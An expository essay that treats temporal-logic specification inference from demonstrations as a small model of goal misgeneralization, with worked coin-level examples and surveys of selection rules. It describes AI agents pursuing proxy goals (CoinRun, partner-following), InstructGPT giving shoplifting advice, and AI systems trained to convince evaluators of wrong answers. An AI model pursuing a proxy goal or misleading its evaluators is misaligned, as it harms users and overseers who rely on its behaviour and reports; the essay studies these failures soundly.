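# Ambiguous demonstrations in temporal logic inference as a small-scale model of goal misgeneralization

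## Goals as temporal formulas and goals learned by networks

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how a situation changes over time, for example that a robot reaches its charger at some point, or that it never enters a certain room. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs, and roboticists now use it to specify tasks. Writing the formulas by hand is error-prone, so some researchers use programs to infer them from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task properly. Usually many formulas fit the same recordings.

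Training a neural network on reward can leave a similar ambiguity. Several goals may fit the behavior that earned reward, and that behavior alone does not show which one the network will pursue once its surroundings change. If the network then skillfully pursues the wrong goal, AI safety researchers call it goal misgeneralization. Formula inference looks like a small-scale model of this problem. The ambiguity is much the same, but a program can list the candidate formulas and a person can read them. Papers in the two fields seldom cite each other, so most of this comparison is an inference from their separate results.

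### Traces and temporal operators

An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each time step, such as "The robot is in the lab" (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*). A trace records which atomic propositions held at each step of one run. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses only two propositions, pickup and deliver, for a service robot that fetches and delivers objects. If the robot drives to an object, picks it up, drives on and delivers it in a run of four steps, numbered 0 to 3, the trace is { }; {pickup}; { }; {deliver}.

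A temporal formula is a statement about a whole trace. It combines atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if ... then" (→) and a few temporal operators. The standard definitions for traces that end come from De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. For step i of a trace whose last step is n, they amount to this:

- X φ ("next") holds if i < n and φ holds at step i + 1. In the run above, X pickup holds at step 0.
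- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at some step j between i and n, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j. Example: ¬deliver U pickup, the robot delivers nothing before its first pickup.
- F φ ("at some point") is short for true U φ. Example: F deliver, the robot makes a delivery sooner or later.
- G φ ("at every point") is short for ¬F¬φ. Example: G ¬(pickup ∧ deliver), the robot never picks up and delivers in the same step.

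A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. The run above satisfies all four examples.

In "φ until ψ", ψ must eventually come true, and φ need never hold if ψ is already true, so the operator differs a little from the English word. At the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false for any φ because there is no next step. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, also includes a "weak" next that is true there. Over infinite traces, GF kitchen means that the robot keeps returning to the kitchen, which is how Tumova and colleagues express a patrol. Over a finite trace, GF φ means only that φ holds at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out. The finite reading is the relevant one for inference from demonstrations, because demonstrations end.

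Operators can be nested, as in the task that Roy and Huang have in mind for their robot, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). This means that whenever the robot picks something up, from the next step on it picks up nothing more until it has made a delivery. The four-step run satisfies this formula, but the trace {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver} does not, because a second pickup comes before the delivery. Both traces satisfy a looser formula, G(pickup → F deliver).

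### Inferring the formula behind a demonstration

Suppose the formula is unknown and only the runs are available. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) formulates the problem using a model of how the environment responds to actions, a set of traces from a teacher trying to demonstrate an unknown specification, and a class of candidate specifications. The task is to find the candidate that the teacher was most probably demonstrating. In this version, the teacher may make occasional mistakes. In the stricter version, every demonstration succeeds, so the program receives no examples of failure.

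Researchers have practical reasons for leaving failures out. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) gives the example of a robot barista that has to fill a cup, grasp it and deliver it. Most earlier methods needed examples of the task going wrong as well as right, which here would mean asking the demonstrator to spill the drink or crash into something. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about medical devices and self-driving cars, where a negative example may involve injuring a patient or pedestrian.

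A formula is consistent if every demonstration satisfies it. The candidate set, which the learning literature calls the version space, contains all consistent formulas in the language that the program searches. For a set of demonstrations D and a language L,

C(D) = {φ in L : every trace in D satisfies φ}.

If the size of formulas is limited, this set is finite and a program can enumerate it. Roy and Huang's experiments involve up to 5.1 million candidate formulas.

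A successful demonstration eliminates only the formulas it violates. If φ remains and φ implies ψ, then ψ remains too, because any trace that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ. So no number of proper deliveries will eliminate the looser G(pickup → F deliver) while the intended formula remains. Successes can never eliminate the formula "true", because every trace satisfies it, and Roy and colleagues call learning from successes alone ill-posed for this reason. Labeling the single trace {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver} "unacceptable" does eliminate the looser formula. The learner that Roy and Huang built gets such labels, and in their worked run the simulated user rejects exactly this trace.

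Because more than one formula fits the data, the program needs a selection rule, a stated criterion for choosing among the candidates. A common rule is to take the smallest formula, but this does not always narrow the choice to one. Neider and Gavran (2018) note in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* that several smallest formulas with different meanings can fit the same sample, and their algorithm does not rank them.

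A bad choice may go unnoticed until the environment changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a numerical reward rather than a formula. The demonstrations came from a grid with recharging tiles and lava. An agent that maximized the inferred reward recharged and avoided the lava, as it should. When one recharging tile was removed, the best path under the same reward led through the lava. They use the example to argue for logical specifications over numerical rewards. The argument is strong when the program has found the right specification, but a formula that merely fits the demonstrations can also fail in a new grid.

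### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts from the ordinary picture of machine learning, in which training searches a family of functions f_θ, with parameters θ, for one that scores high on the training data. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well in training but behave differently on the test data. Which one training arrives at depends partly on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters, and partly on the model's inductive biases, which are whatever in a learner, beyond its data, makes it reach one fitting solution sooner than another.

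One of their examples uses simple arithmetic and no neural network. An assistant learns a user's taste in flights from two past bookings. It values a flight as a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it searches for weights that give each booked flight the highest score among the options. The user, Alice, hates stops and mildly prefers cheap daytime flights, so her true weights are (−1, −5, −3). Both times, however, she took the only non-stop flight on offer, which was a night flight. The weights (1, −5, 2), which favor expensive night flights, therefore fit just as well. Under these weights, her first booking scores 7 + 2 = 9, and the alternatives score 4 − 5 + 2 = 1 and 8 − 5 = 3. The assistant happens to learn these weights, and from the next list it books the flight Alice would like least. The weights that fit her bookings form a region that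 can be plotted, and this region is in effect a candidate set.

Different behavior at test is some kind of misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues add two notions to define when it is goal misgeneralization. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, would make it do the task well there. Its behavior is consistent with the goal of doing a task if, without any tuning, an observer can view the behavior as doing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. This other goal, called the proxy goal, required the same or nearly the same behavior in training as the intended goal.

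The definition is about behavior. It does not require the network to represent its goal, and it allows several goals to be consistent with the same behavior. Its weakness is the phrase "a little tuning", which has no agreed threshold and which Shah and colleagues call provisional. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines the term only for reinforcement learning, using a statistical test of whether a policy looks goal-directed. Its definition does not require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal.

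The usual example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a platform video game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran capably to the end of the level.

An agent can also fail in a new environment because it no longer does anything sensible, and Shah and colleagues use a single agent to show how this differs from goal misgeneralization. The agent has to visit colored spheres in an order that it does not know at the start. In training, it learns to follow a bot that visits them in the right order. If the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. If they replace the bot with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoids the obstacles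 skillfully, but it follows the bot and collects repeated penalties. This is goal misgeneralization, with "follow the partner" as the proxy goal. It also leads to a lower score than standing still or moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Specification gaming is different again, because the feedback itself is wrong and the highest-scoring behavior is not what the designers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. The sphere agent, however, earned reward only for correct spheres, so its feedback was correct but did not fully specify the goal.

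In practice it can be hard to tell whether a goal misgeneralized or the feedback was at fault. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. If its training consisted mostly of innocent questions, then "give an informative answer" was a goal that fit the training, and the shoplifting advice is an example of goal misgeneralization. But the human labelers were told to rank helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

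### Where the two cases correspond

| | Formula inference | Network that learns from reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner gets | Demonstrations | Training episodes |
| What this leaves open | Candidate set | Goals that fit the training behavior |
| What decides between them | Selection rule | Inductive bias |
| Where a wrong choice shows | New environment | Distribution shift |

A distribution shift is a change between the situations encountered in training and those encountered afterwards. In both columns, the error becomes visible only in a distinguishing situation, where the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behavior.

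The analogy is loosest in the third row, because a selection rule is written down and a programmer can replace it, while nobody has written down the inductive bias of a large network. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to win when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal or comes up more often in training. The first condition resembles a preference for short formulas. This is only an expectation, though, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a predictive understanding of such behavior as lacking.

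The two columns also differ in whose goal they concern. An inference program guesses the demonstrator's goal and outputs a formula, which someone may or may not act on. A network acquires a goal of its own, in the behavioral sense above. A wrong formula misdescribes the demonstrator's goal, whereas a network could in principle represent the intended goal accurately and still pursue something else. Shah and colleagues describe such a case, a hypothetical scheduling assistant from before the COVID-19 pandemic that keeps booking restaurants even though it accurately represents its user's current preference for video calls. Their flight assistant belongs in the left-hand column because it infers its goal from someone else's choices, but it then acts on the result.

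The program also receives only successes, while a reinforcement learning agent typically learns from records of a state, an action, the reward and the next state, which include its failures. By the argument about looser formulas, this should be an advantage, because failures can exclude goals that successes never will. An agent with a goal as loose as "true" would not score well for long. But failures help only if they occur in training. The sphere agent received penalties in training, but its partner always led it the right way, so no penalty counted against following the partner. Formula learners that receive both accepted and rejected traces are closer to the agent in this respect. Roy and Huang's learner has an advantage over both because it requests labels for traces on which two surviving formulas disagree.

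## A worked example: four goals that fit the same demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on CoinRun levels that fit two different goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. In a much smaller version of the game, a reader can list every goal that fits the training levels and work out what an agent with each goal would do in a new level. The version below and its counts do not come from a paper, but a reader can check the counts by hand.

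The example uses two atomic propositions, c ("the agent is at the coin") and e ("the agent is at the end of the level"). At each step, neither holds, c alone holds, e alone holds, or both hold. In training the coin lies at the end, so c alone and e alone never occur. The demonstrator starts away from the end, walks to it and stops there. For a walk of three steps the trace is { }; { }; { }; {c, e}. A longer level only adds steps where neither holds to the front of the trace.

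### Counting the goals that fit

Suppose the program searches for goals of the form F β, meaning "at some point, β", where β is any statement built from c and e with "not", "and" and "or". The meaning of β depends only on which of the four combinations of c and e make it true, so β can have 2⁴ = 16 different meanings.

The training traces contain only the combinations "neither" and "both", so F β fails on them only if β is false for each of these two. This rules out 4 of the 16 possibilities for β, such as c ∧ ¬e, and leaves 12 that are consistent with the traces.

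Eight of the twelve are true for "neither", for example F ¬c. The agent satisfies such a goal at step 0, before it moves, and has no reason to go anywhere. The remaining four require it to move:

| Goal | Neither | c alone | e alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F c | no | yes | no | yes |
| F e | no | no | yes | yes |
| F(c ∨ e) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| F(c ∧ e) | no | no | no | yes |

A "yes" means the combination completes the goal. The four goals agree in the outer columns, the only ones that appear in training, and together they cover every possible pattern of answers in the middle columns.

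Failed runs would rule out only the eight idle goals. An agent that never reaches the coin leaves a trace of empty steps, and labeling this trace unacceptable eliminates every goal that is true for "neither". The other four goals agree on every trace that can occur in a training level. Roy and Huang call two formulas equivalent relative to an environment if every trace that is feasible there satisfies either both of them or neither. When their learner finds no feasible trace that separates a rival formula from its current hypothesis, it discards the rival without asking the user. In the coin levels it would keep one of the four goals, discard the other three and stop. This is consistent with their theorem, which guarantees the right formula only up to this kind of equivalence.

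The same property also reduces the number of queries needed for learning. In addition to ten initial traces, their learner needed an average of 2.5 queries when it was confined to an environment and 6.2 when it could ask about arbitrary traces. The comparison is rough because the two sets of target formulas were different, but an environment can only reduce the number of distinctions the learner has to draw. Drawing fewer distinctions has no downside as long as the robot never leaves the environment.

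Prohibitions are ambiguous in a similar way. A formula G β ("at every point, β") is consistent only if β is true for "neither" and for "both", which leaves four possibilities: G true, G(c → e), G(e → c) and G(c ↔ e). G(c → e) forbids the agent from being at the coin unless it is also at the end, so an agent that obeyed it would steer around a coin in the middle of a level. Every training run, including the failed ones, satisfies all four formulas. None of them would make an agent move, but a program that is allowed to join formulas with "and" could attach one to a goal, as in F c ∧ G(c → e). Each of the two unseen combinations could then complete the goal, be permitted without completing it, or be forbidden. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 goals with different meanings, and the table lists the four that forbid nothing.

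### Two T-junctions

Now the level is a T-junction. The agent stands at the junction, with the coin 2 steps to the left and the end 4 steps to the right. It has a perfect planner, which finds a shortest path that satisfies the agent's goal, and the agent stops where that path ends.

The agent goes left with F c and right with F e. With F(c ∨ e) it goes left because the coin is nearer. F(c ∧ e) has no solution, since no place in this level is both the coin and the end, so what the agent does depends on how the planner behaves when it finds no path. If the agent stands still or wanders, an onlooker will probably conclude that it cannot handle junctions, although it plans correctly and only its goal is wrong. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues count an agent that gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end as a failure of capability, so by that standard F(c ∧ e) would never be counted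 as a wrong goal.

With the distances swapped, F(c ∨ e) leads to the right:

| Goal | Coin 2 left, end 4 right | Coin 4 left, end 2 right |
|---|---|---|
| F c | left | left |
| F e | right | right |
| F(c ∨ e) | left | right |
| F(c ∧ e) | no path | no path |

Each row of the table is different, but neither column alone is enough to tell all four goals apart. No single level with a single starting point would be enough, whatever its layout. A shortest path to "coin or end" finishes at one of the two, so it is also a shortest path to that one. An agent with the goal F(c ∨ e) can therefore be mistaken for one that wants the coin or one that wants the end.

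Researchers in goal recognition design alter environments so that an observer can identify an agent's goal early. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) includes a grid world that gets the best possible score on this measure, because the shortest paths to its two goals do not overlap and the first move reveals the goal. The T-junction has the same property if F c and F e are the only candidate goals, but loses it if F(c ∨ e) is also a candidate. In the training levels, the paths overlap completely.

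Results on inferring numerical rewards are similar. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) concludes that observing behavior in two environments is typically enough to identify the reward, provided the environments differ in the right way. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls ambiguity "experimental" when it comes from observing the agent in too few environments. It shows that if the learner can choose the environments, the number it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states. Experimenters working with a neural network have no list of four goals and cannot calculate which layouts they need, so they test many. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* covers more than 100 ways of training an agent and tests each resulting agent in over 250 changed environments.

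### A demonstration that passes the end

The two junctions show which goal an agent already has, but an inference program needs a new demonstration to find the demonstrator's goal. Suppose the intended goal is F c, and the demonstrator plays a level in which the only way to the coin leads past the end. The trace is { }; {e}; { }; {c}.

If the program checks only for consistency, this trace eliminates only F(c ∧ e) from the four goals and none of the eight idle goals. F c holds because the demonstrator reaches the coin, and F e holds because the demonstrator was at the end along the way, so F(c ∨ e) holds too. A walk straight to the coin, { }; { }; {c}, would have been a little better because it also eliminates F e. No number of such walks would eliminate F(c ∨ e), because F c implies it.

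A demonstration that includes more combinations of truth values eliminates fewer goals of the form F β, because F β fails only if β is false at every step. It eliminates more prohibitions, because a single step can violate G β. The walk past the end eliminates G(c → e), G(e → c) and G(c ↔ e), and leaves only the goal G true.

If the program assumes that the demonstrator stops as soon as the task is done, β must be false at every step before the last and true at the last. The training demonstrations then reduce the 16 possibilities to 4. They eliminate the idle goals, among others, because a demonstrator with an idle goal would never have set out. The new demonstration, the walk past the end, reduces the 4 to 1. The demonstrator was at the end in step 1 and kept going, so e alone does not complete the task, which eliminates F e and F(c ∨ e). The demonstrator stopped at the coin, so c alone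 does complete it, and only F c is left.

The assumption is effective because it provides examples of failure that the demonstrator never had to perform. The full trace is an example of a finished task, and every prefix that ends before the last step is an example of an unfinished one. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) also turns learning from demonstrations into learning from labeled examples, for a much wider range of tasks. This approach isn't available in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), because all traces there have the same fixed length, so where a demonstration stops carries no information.

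Chou and colleagues, who make a related assumption about efficient demonstrators, ran into the same ambiguity with a simulated robot. The robot had to go to a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal position, while avoiding two obstacles. On one floor map, the most efficient path that visited the mug before the coffee machine also reached the coffee machine before the goal. From a demonstration on this map, their program returned a formula without the rule that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because ignoring that rule would not have allowed a more efficient path. They then added a demonstration on a second map, where the robot doubled back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. Going to the goal first would have been more efficient, so the detour was evidence that the coffee machine had to come first, and the program recovered the complete order.

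### Each new combination halves the set

The count extends to any number of propositions. With n propositions there are 2ⁿ combinations. β can be true or false for each of them, which gives 2^(2ⁿ) possible goals of the form F β. If the demonstrator stops once the task is done, every combination that appears in a demonstration settles one of these choices: "false" if it appears before the last step, and "true" if it appears at the last step. After m different combinations, the number of goals left is

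2^(2ⁿ − m).

For the coin levels, n = 2 and m = 2, so 2² = 4 goals remain. The walk past the end raises m to 4 and leaves one goal. With five propositions that are all false until the last step and all true there, m is again 2, but 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 goals remain. Each combination that a demonstration shows for the first time halves the set of remaining goals. Repeated combinations don't change the set, so a million more levels with the coin at the end would leave the same four goals.

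This is a version of a textbook result. Vidal's university lecture slide *Unbiased Learner* describes a learner that allows every hypothesis expressible with "and", "or" and "not". For any unseen case, exactly half of the remaining hypotheses label it positive and half label it negative, so the learner cannot generalize and would have to see every case. In the coin levels, c alone is a success under two of the four goals but not under the other two, so a majority vote among the goals gives no answer.

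The number of propositions is partly up to whoever describes the game. Langosco and colleagues mention that a CoinRun agent that runs to the right could also be heading for a tall wall, because in training the coin always lies next to one. Adding "the agent is at the wall" as a third proposition raises the number of goals that fit from 4 to 2^(8 − 2) = 64, even though the agent and its training haven't changed.

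Such numbers overstate the practical problem, because some combinations may be impossible in every level the agent will ever enter, and goals that differ only on those combinations are interchangeable. If k combinations can occur, including the m already seen, the remaining goals fall into 2^(k − m) groups that differ in practice. A distribution shift causes problems by raising k. In training k was 2, and the four goals formed a single group. At the T-junctions c alone and e alone also become possible, so k rises to 4 and the group splits into four.

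The large numbers also depend on allowing every β. If β may only be a list of propositions joined by "and", then 31 goals fit the five-proposition case instead of a billion, one for each non-empty selection from the five. But this restriction also excludes F(c ∨ e), so if the demonstrator had that goal in mind, the program's list no longer includes the right answer.

### What the example takes for granted

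The program starts with the definitions of c and e and can check at each step whether they hold, whereas a CoinRun agent gets only pixels. Chou and colleagues tried to learn the propositions along with the formula, for a simulated quadrotor that had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. Their program had no labels for these four areas. After one demonstration it had swapped the building with one of the regions, and it needed a second to identify all four correctly.

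The traces also contain no errors. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, drop this assumption because sensors fail and data goes missing. For each recorded trace, they generate a group of similar traces that may be what really happened, and require the formula to fit at least one trace in each group. Suppose one truth value in each trace of the coin example may be wrong. The final {c, e} could then have been {c} or {e}, and 15 of the 16 goals become consistent instead of 12. The walk past the end no longer eliminates any goals, because its {e} could have been {c, e}.

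In this example, the demonstrator, like the planner, makes no mistakes. Someone who wanted to reach the end but walked past it without noticing and gave up at the coin would leave the same trace that singled out F c. If the demonstrator is unreliable, the stopping assumption can therefore eliminate the intended goal, which a consistency check would have kept.

The restriction to F β matters most, because linear temporal logic can also express "go to the end and then to the coin", F(e ∧ F c). This goal fits the training levels, where the demonstrator reaches the end and the coin at the same time. It also fits the walk past the end, even if we assume the demonstrator stops once the task is done, because the task is complete only at the coin. Ruling it out requires another demonstration, in which the demonstrator walks to the coin without passing the end.

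In the full language, no finite set of demonstrations narrows the candidates to one goal. Ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) point out in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* that no finite set of finite traces separates a formula such as F c from all of its time-limited versions, "reach the coin within n steps". A walk that takes more than n steps to reach the coin eliminates the version with limit n, but versions with high enough limits remain. Failed runs do not help, because a run that never reaches the coin violates both F c and every time-limited version.

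Leaving out "next" and "or", which the time limits require, does not help either. With only F and "and", F(c ∧ e) still has rivals that alternate between the coin and the end, F(c ∧ F(e ∧ F(c ∧ ...))). An agent can satisfy one of these by reaching a single spot where c and e hold together, or by going back and forth often enough. If the formula requires more visits than the longest example has steps, no example is long enough for the second method, so the rival agrees with F(c ∧ e) on all of them. For most fragments of the logic that ten Cate and colleagues examined, finite traces cannot uniquely identify every formula. Schematic examples, which are patterns such as "any number of empty steps, then the coin", can identify more. One such pattern separates F c from all of its time-limited versions, but a demonstrator can only perform single instances of it.

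## How inference programs choose among formulas that fit

The limits that ten Cate and colleagues found apply to finite sets of examples, but even an endless supply would not be enough if every example were positive, meaning that it showed a success. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learners that receive an endless stream of examples and may revise their guess after each one. Such a learner identifies its target "in the limit" if it eventually reaches the right guess and never changes it. According to Roy and colleagues, Gold's work rules this out for temporal formulas over finite traces when all the examples are positive.

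The goal F c, "reach the coin at some point", shows why. Infinitely many traces satisfy it; call them w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. Any finite set of these traces also has a formula that only they satisfy. Suppose a teacher shows w₁ repeatedly until the learner guesses "exactly w₁". The learner must eventually guess this, because it could be the target. The teacher then adds w₂, repeats both traces until the learner guesses "exactly w₁ and w₂", and continues this way. The full stream contains every trace that satisfies F c and no others, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on F c.

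Failed runs remove this obstacle. If the stream also contains every unacceptable trace, labeled as such, the learner can list all formulas and always guess the first one that fits the examples so far. Some example eventually rules out each wrong formula listed before the correct one. The learner therefore ends up with a correct formula, but it can never verify this, because some wrong formulas always fit the finite number of examples it has seen.

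Given only successful demonstrations, the formula "true" always fits, so a program needs a selection rule to return anything else. Researchers have chosen rules that favor different formulas.

### The shortest formula or the strictest

Neider and Gavran's algorithm looks for a formula of size one, then size two, and so on, where size is the number of distinct subformulas. F c has size two (c and F c), and F(c ∧ e) has size four. At each size, a propositional logic solver searches for a formula that every accepted trace satisfies and every rejected trace violates. The algorithm stops at the first size where one exists. Without a limit on size, the task would be trivial. For each pair of an accepted and a rejected trace, a program could describe the first step at which they differ, then join these descriptions into one long formula that fits the data without explaining it.

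Neider and Gavran's main reason for preferring small formulas is that people find them easier to understand. That is a good reason, but being easier to understand doesn't make a formula more likely to be the one the demonstrator had in mind. A user who doubts the first answer can ask the program for other formulas that fit.

In the coin levels, no formula of size one fits the demonstrations. At size two, F c, F e and ¬c all fit, but ¬c only means that the agent doesn't start at the coin. Adding a failed run, in which the agent never reaches the coin, eliminates ¬c and leaves a tie between F c and F e. The program returns whichever its solver happens to find.

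Roy and colleagues look for a strict formula instead of a short one. The user sets a maximum size n, and the program searches the consistent formulas up to that size for one where no other candidate allows only some of the same traces and no others. It starts from "true" and moves to stricter formulas until it can find no stricter one. Without the size limit, the strictest formula would allow only the demonstrations. More than one formula can qualify, since two formulas may each allow traces that the other forbids. The program returns one of them, and Roy and colleagues leave finding all of them to future work.

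For the coin levels with n = 4, this program could return F(c ∧ e) but not F c, because F(c ∧ e) also fits and allows fewer traces. With n = 2, F(c ∧ e) is too long, so the program could return F c. By choosing n, the user therefore influences which goal the program infers, probably without realizing it.

### A probability for every formula

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Ankit Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) assigns a probability to each formula instead of committing to one. (The Shah of the goal misgeneralization paper is Rohin Shah.) Every formula has the same three parts: conditions that must always hold, subtasks to complete, and rules about the order of subtasks. Before processing any demonstration, the program includes each possible condition and subtask with probability 0.8 and draws the order rules from a random process.

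The demonstrations then shift these probabilities. If a demonstration satisfies a formula with N clauses, its likelihood under that formula is proportional to 2ᴺ. So each demonstration that satisfies two formulas favors the one with an extra clause by a factor of two. The idea comes from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum's "size principle", under which examples that fit both a narrow and a broad hypothesis support the narrow one more, because it would be a coincidence for all of them to fit it if only the broad one were true. A demonstration that violates a formula makes it much less probable but doesn't eliminate it. The penalty is meant to let one violation cancel the evidence from four compliant demonstrations.

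In a simulated task, an agent had to visit four points in a fixed order while avoiding threats. When the program treated all satisfying demonstrations as equally likely, it assigned high probability to simple formulas that captured little of the task. With the size principle, it came much closer to the true formula.

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations*, extended the method to failed runs and described more fully an experiment in which people set a dinner table. Six participants provided 71 demonstrations with up to eight pieces, such as plates, cutlery and a mug, while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true task required that the wrists stay clear of a centerpiece, that every piece the meal called for end up in its place, and that the large plate be placed before the small plate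 and the small plate before the bowl.

The result depended on how the program drew its order rules. One version arranged the subtasks in separate chains, and the true formula was among its five most probable candidates however many demonstrations it received. Another version arranged them in trees, which favored longer sequences. Even with all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula included an unintended rule that the fork must come before the spoon. Only 4 of the 71 demonstrations broke this rule. If those four exceptions cancel sixteen of the 67 demonstrations that followed the rule, 51 still support it.

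A strict consistency check would have discarded the fork rule at the first exception. Ankit Shah and colleagues consider such extra rules harmless because they restrict the task too much but don't cause incorrect behavior. This is true of a robot that sets the table, since a table laid fork first is still laid correctly, but a program that used the formula to inspect other people's work would reject four correct demonstrations.

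The researchers also found extra conditions in simulated air-combat exercises, where an expert judged whether each of 24 missions had met its objectives. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The most probable formula included that condition, but it also required shooting down 75% of the enemy fighters and releasing weapons. Neither is part of the objective, but both had often happened in missions that achieved it. The researchers could spot the extra conditions because the result was a formula they could read.

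The same exercises allow a rare direct comparison with neural networks. When the training data contained both successful and failed missions, a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, judged new missions more accurately than the formula method on two of the three objectives. When the transformer was trained only on successes, it classified every mission as a success, as the formula "true" would. The formula method still learned useful conditions from the successes because its rule favors stricter formulas. The accuracy comparison is only suggestive because there were so few missions, but the transformer's failure is what we would expect from the ill-posed problem.

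In the coin levels, each demonstration doubles the odds of F c ∧ F e, "visit the coin and the end", relative to F c. After ten levels the demonstrations favor the longer formula by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The goal F c ∧ F e differs from F(c ∧ e) because the two visits may happen at different times, so an agent can achieve it even where the coin and the end are far apart. The three rules can therefore lead to quite different behavior at a T-junction:

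| Selection rule | A goal it can return | Coin 2 left, end 4 right |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest formula, with one failed run | F c or F e | left or right |
| Strictest formula of size 4 or less | F(c ∧ e) | no path |
| Most probable, with the size principle | F c ∧ F e | left, then right |

All of these goals fit the training levels, so the rule alone decides what the agent does at the junction.

### What a detour reveals

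None of these rules considers the cost of a demonstration, such as the length of its path. The method of Chou and colleagues, which learned the coffee-machine rule from a detour, does. Their simplest example is the task "first p₁, then p₂", where p₁ and p₂ mean being in two regions of a plane:

(¬p₂ U p₁) ∧ F p₂

Two demonstrations, a blue path and a yellow path, run from a start to a goal and visit the regions in this order. The formulas that remain depend on how much the program assumes about the demonstrator.

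The weakest assumption, feasibility, is that the demonstrator satisfies the formula and takes an efficient path through the regions it has decided to visit, though visiting them may serve no purpose. Under this assumption, the program cannot eliminate any formula that the demonstrations satisfy, including "true".

The strongest assumption is global optimality, which means that no other path could have satisfied the formula with less effort. This eliminates F p₁ ∨ F p₂, "visit either region", because the demonstrator could have saved effort by visiting only one. The blue path alone does not eliminate F p₁ ∧ F p₂, "visit both regions in any order", because it is the best path with or without the order rule. The program can tell these two formulas apart only if it also has the yellow path.

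A corridor makes the arithmetic easy. Let p₁ be two steps to the left of the start and p₂ three steps to the right. The demonstrator visits p₁, then p₂, and then walks to a finish, which is one step to the right of the start in the first demonstration and one step to the left in the second. These are the lengths of the shortest paths that satisfy each formula and reach the finish:

| Formula | Finish 1 step right | Finish 1 step left |
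|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 1 |
| F p₁ ∨ F p₂ | 5 | 3 |
| F p₁ ∧ F p₂ | 9 | 9 |
| (¬p₂ U p₁) ∧ F p₂ | 9 | 11 |

The demonstrator walks 9 steps in the first demonstration and 11 in the second. The first demonstration eliminates the top two formulas but fits the other two. The second eliminates F p₁ ∧ F p₂, because a demonstrator who could visit p₁ and p₂ in either order would have gone to p₂ first and saved two steps.

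Checking global optimality means searching for better paths, which takes a lot of computation. Chou and colleagues therefore define an intermediate condition, spec-optimality, that the program can check on the demonstrated path itself. Roughly, if the path could be improved by no longer visiting or avoiding a region, that change must make the formula false. A parameter μ sets how many such changes the program considers at once.

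The blue path has five time steps and touches the first region at step 2 and the second at step 4. The program eliminates F p₁ ∨ F p₂ because the demonstrator could drop either visit, shorten the path and still satisfy that formula. It keeps the true formula because dropping either visit would make it false. In the corridor, the program would also keep F p₁ ∧ F p₂ for the same reason, whichever side the finish is on. Spec-optimality shows there that both visits were necessary, but the program has to compare the path with a different one to determine whether their order was necessary.

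Chou and colleagues prove that the candidate sets are nested. If μ′ is greater than μ, then

C(global) ⊆ C(μ′-spec) ⊆ C(μ-spec) ⊆ C(feasible).

The main step in the proof is to show that a globally optimal path is always spec-optimal. If the demonstrator could have dropped a visit, saved effort and still satisfied the formula, the demonstrated path would not have been globally optimal. Each stronger assumption adds a requirement, so the set of formulas that fit can shrink or stay the same. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it shrinks to one formula. In the coffee-machine experiment, the first demonstration was globally optimal under both the complete formula and the formula that lacked an order rule. The two formulas were also the same size, so a preference for short formulas could not break the tie.

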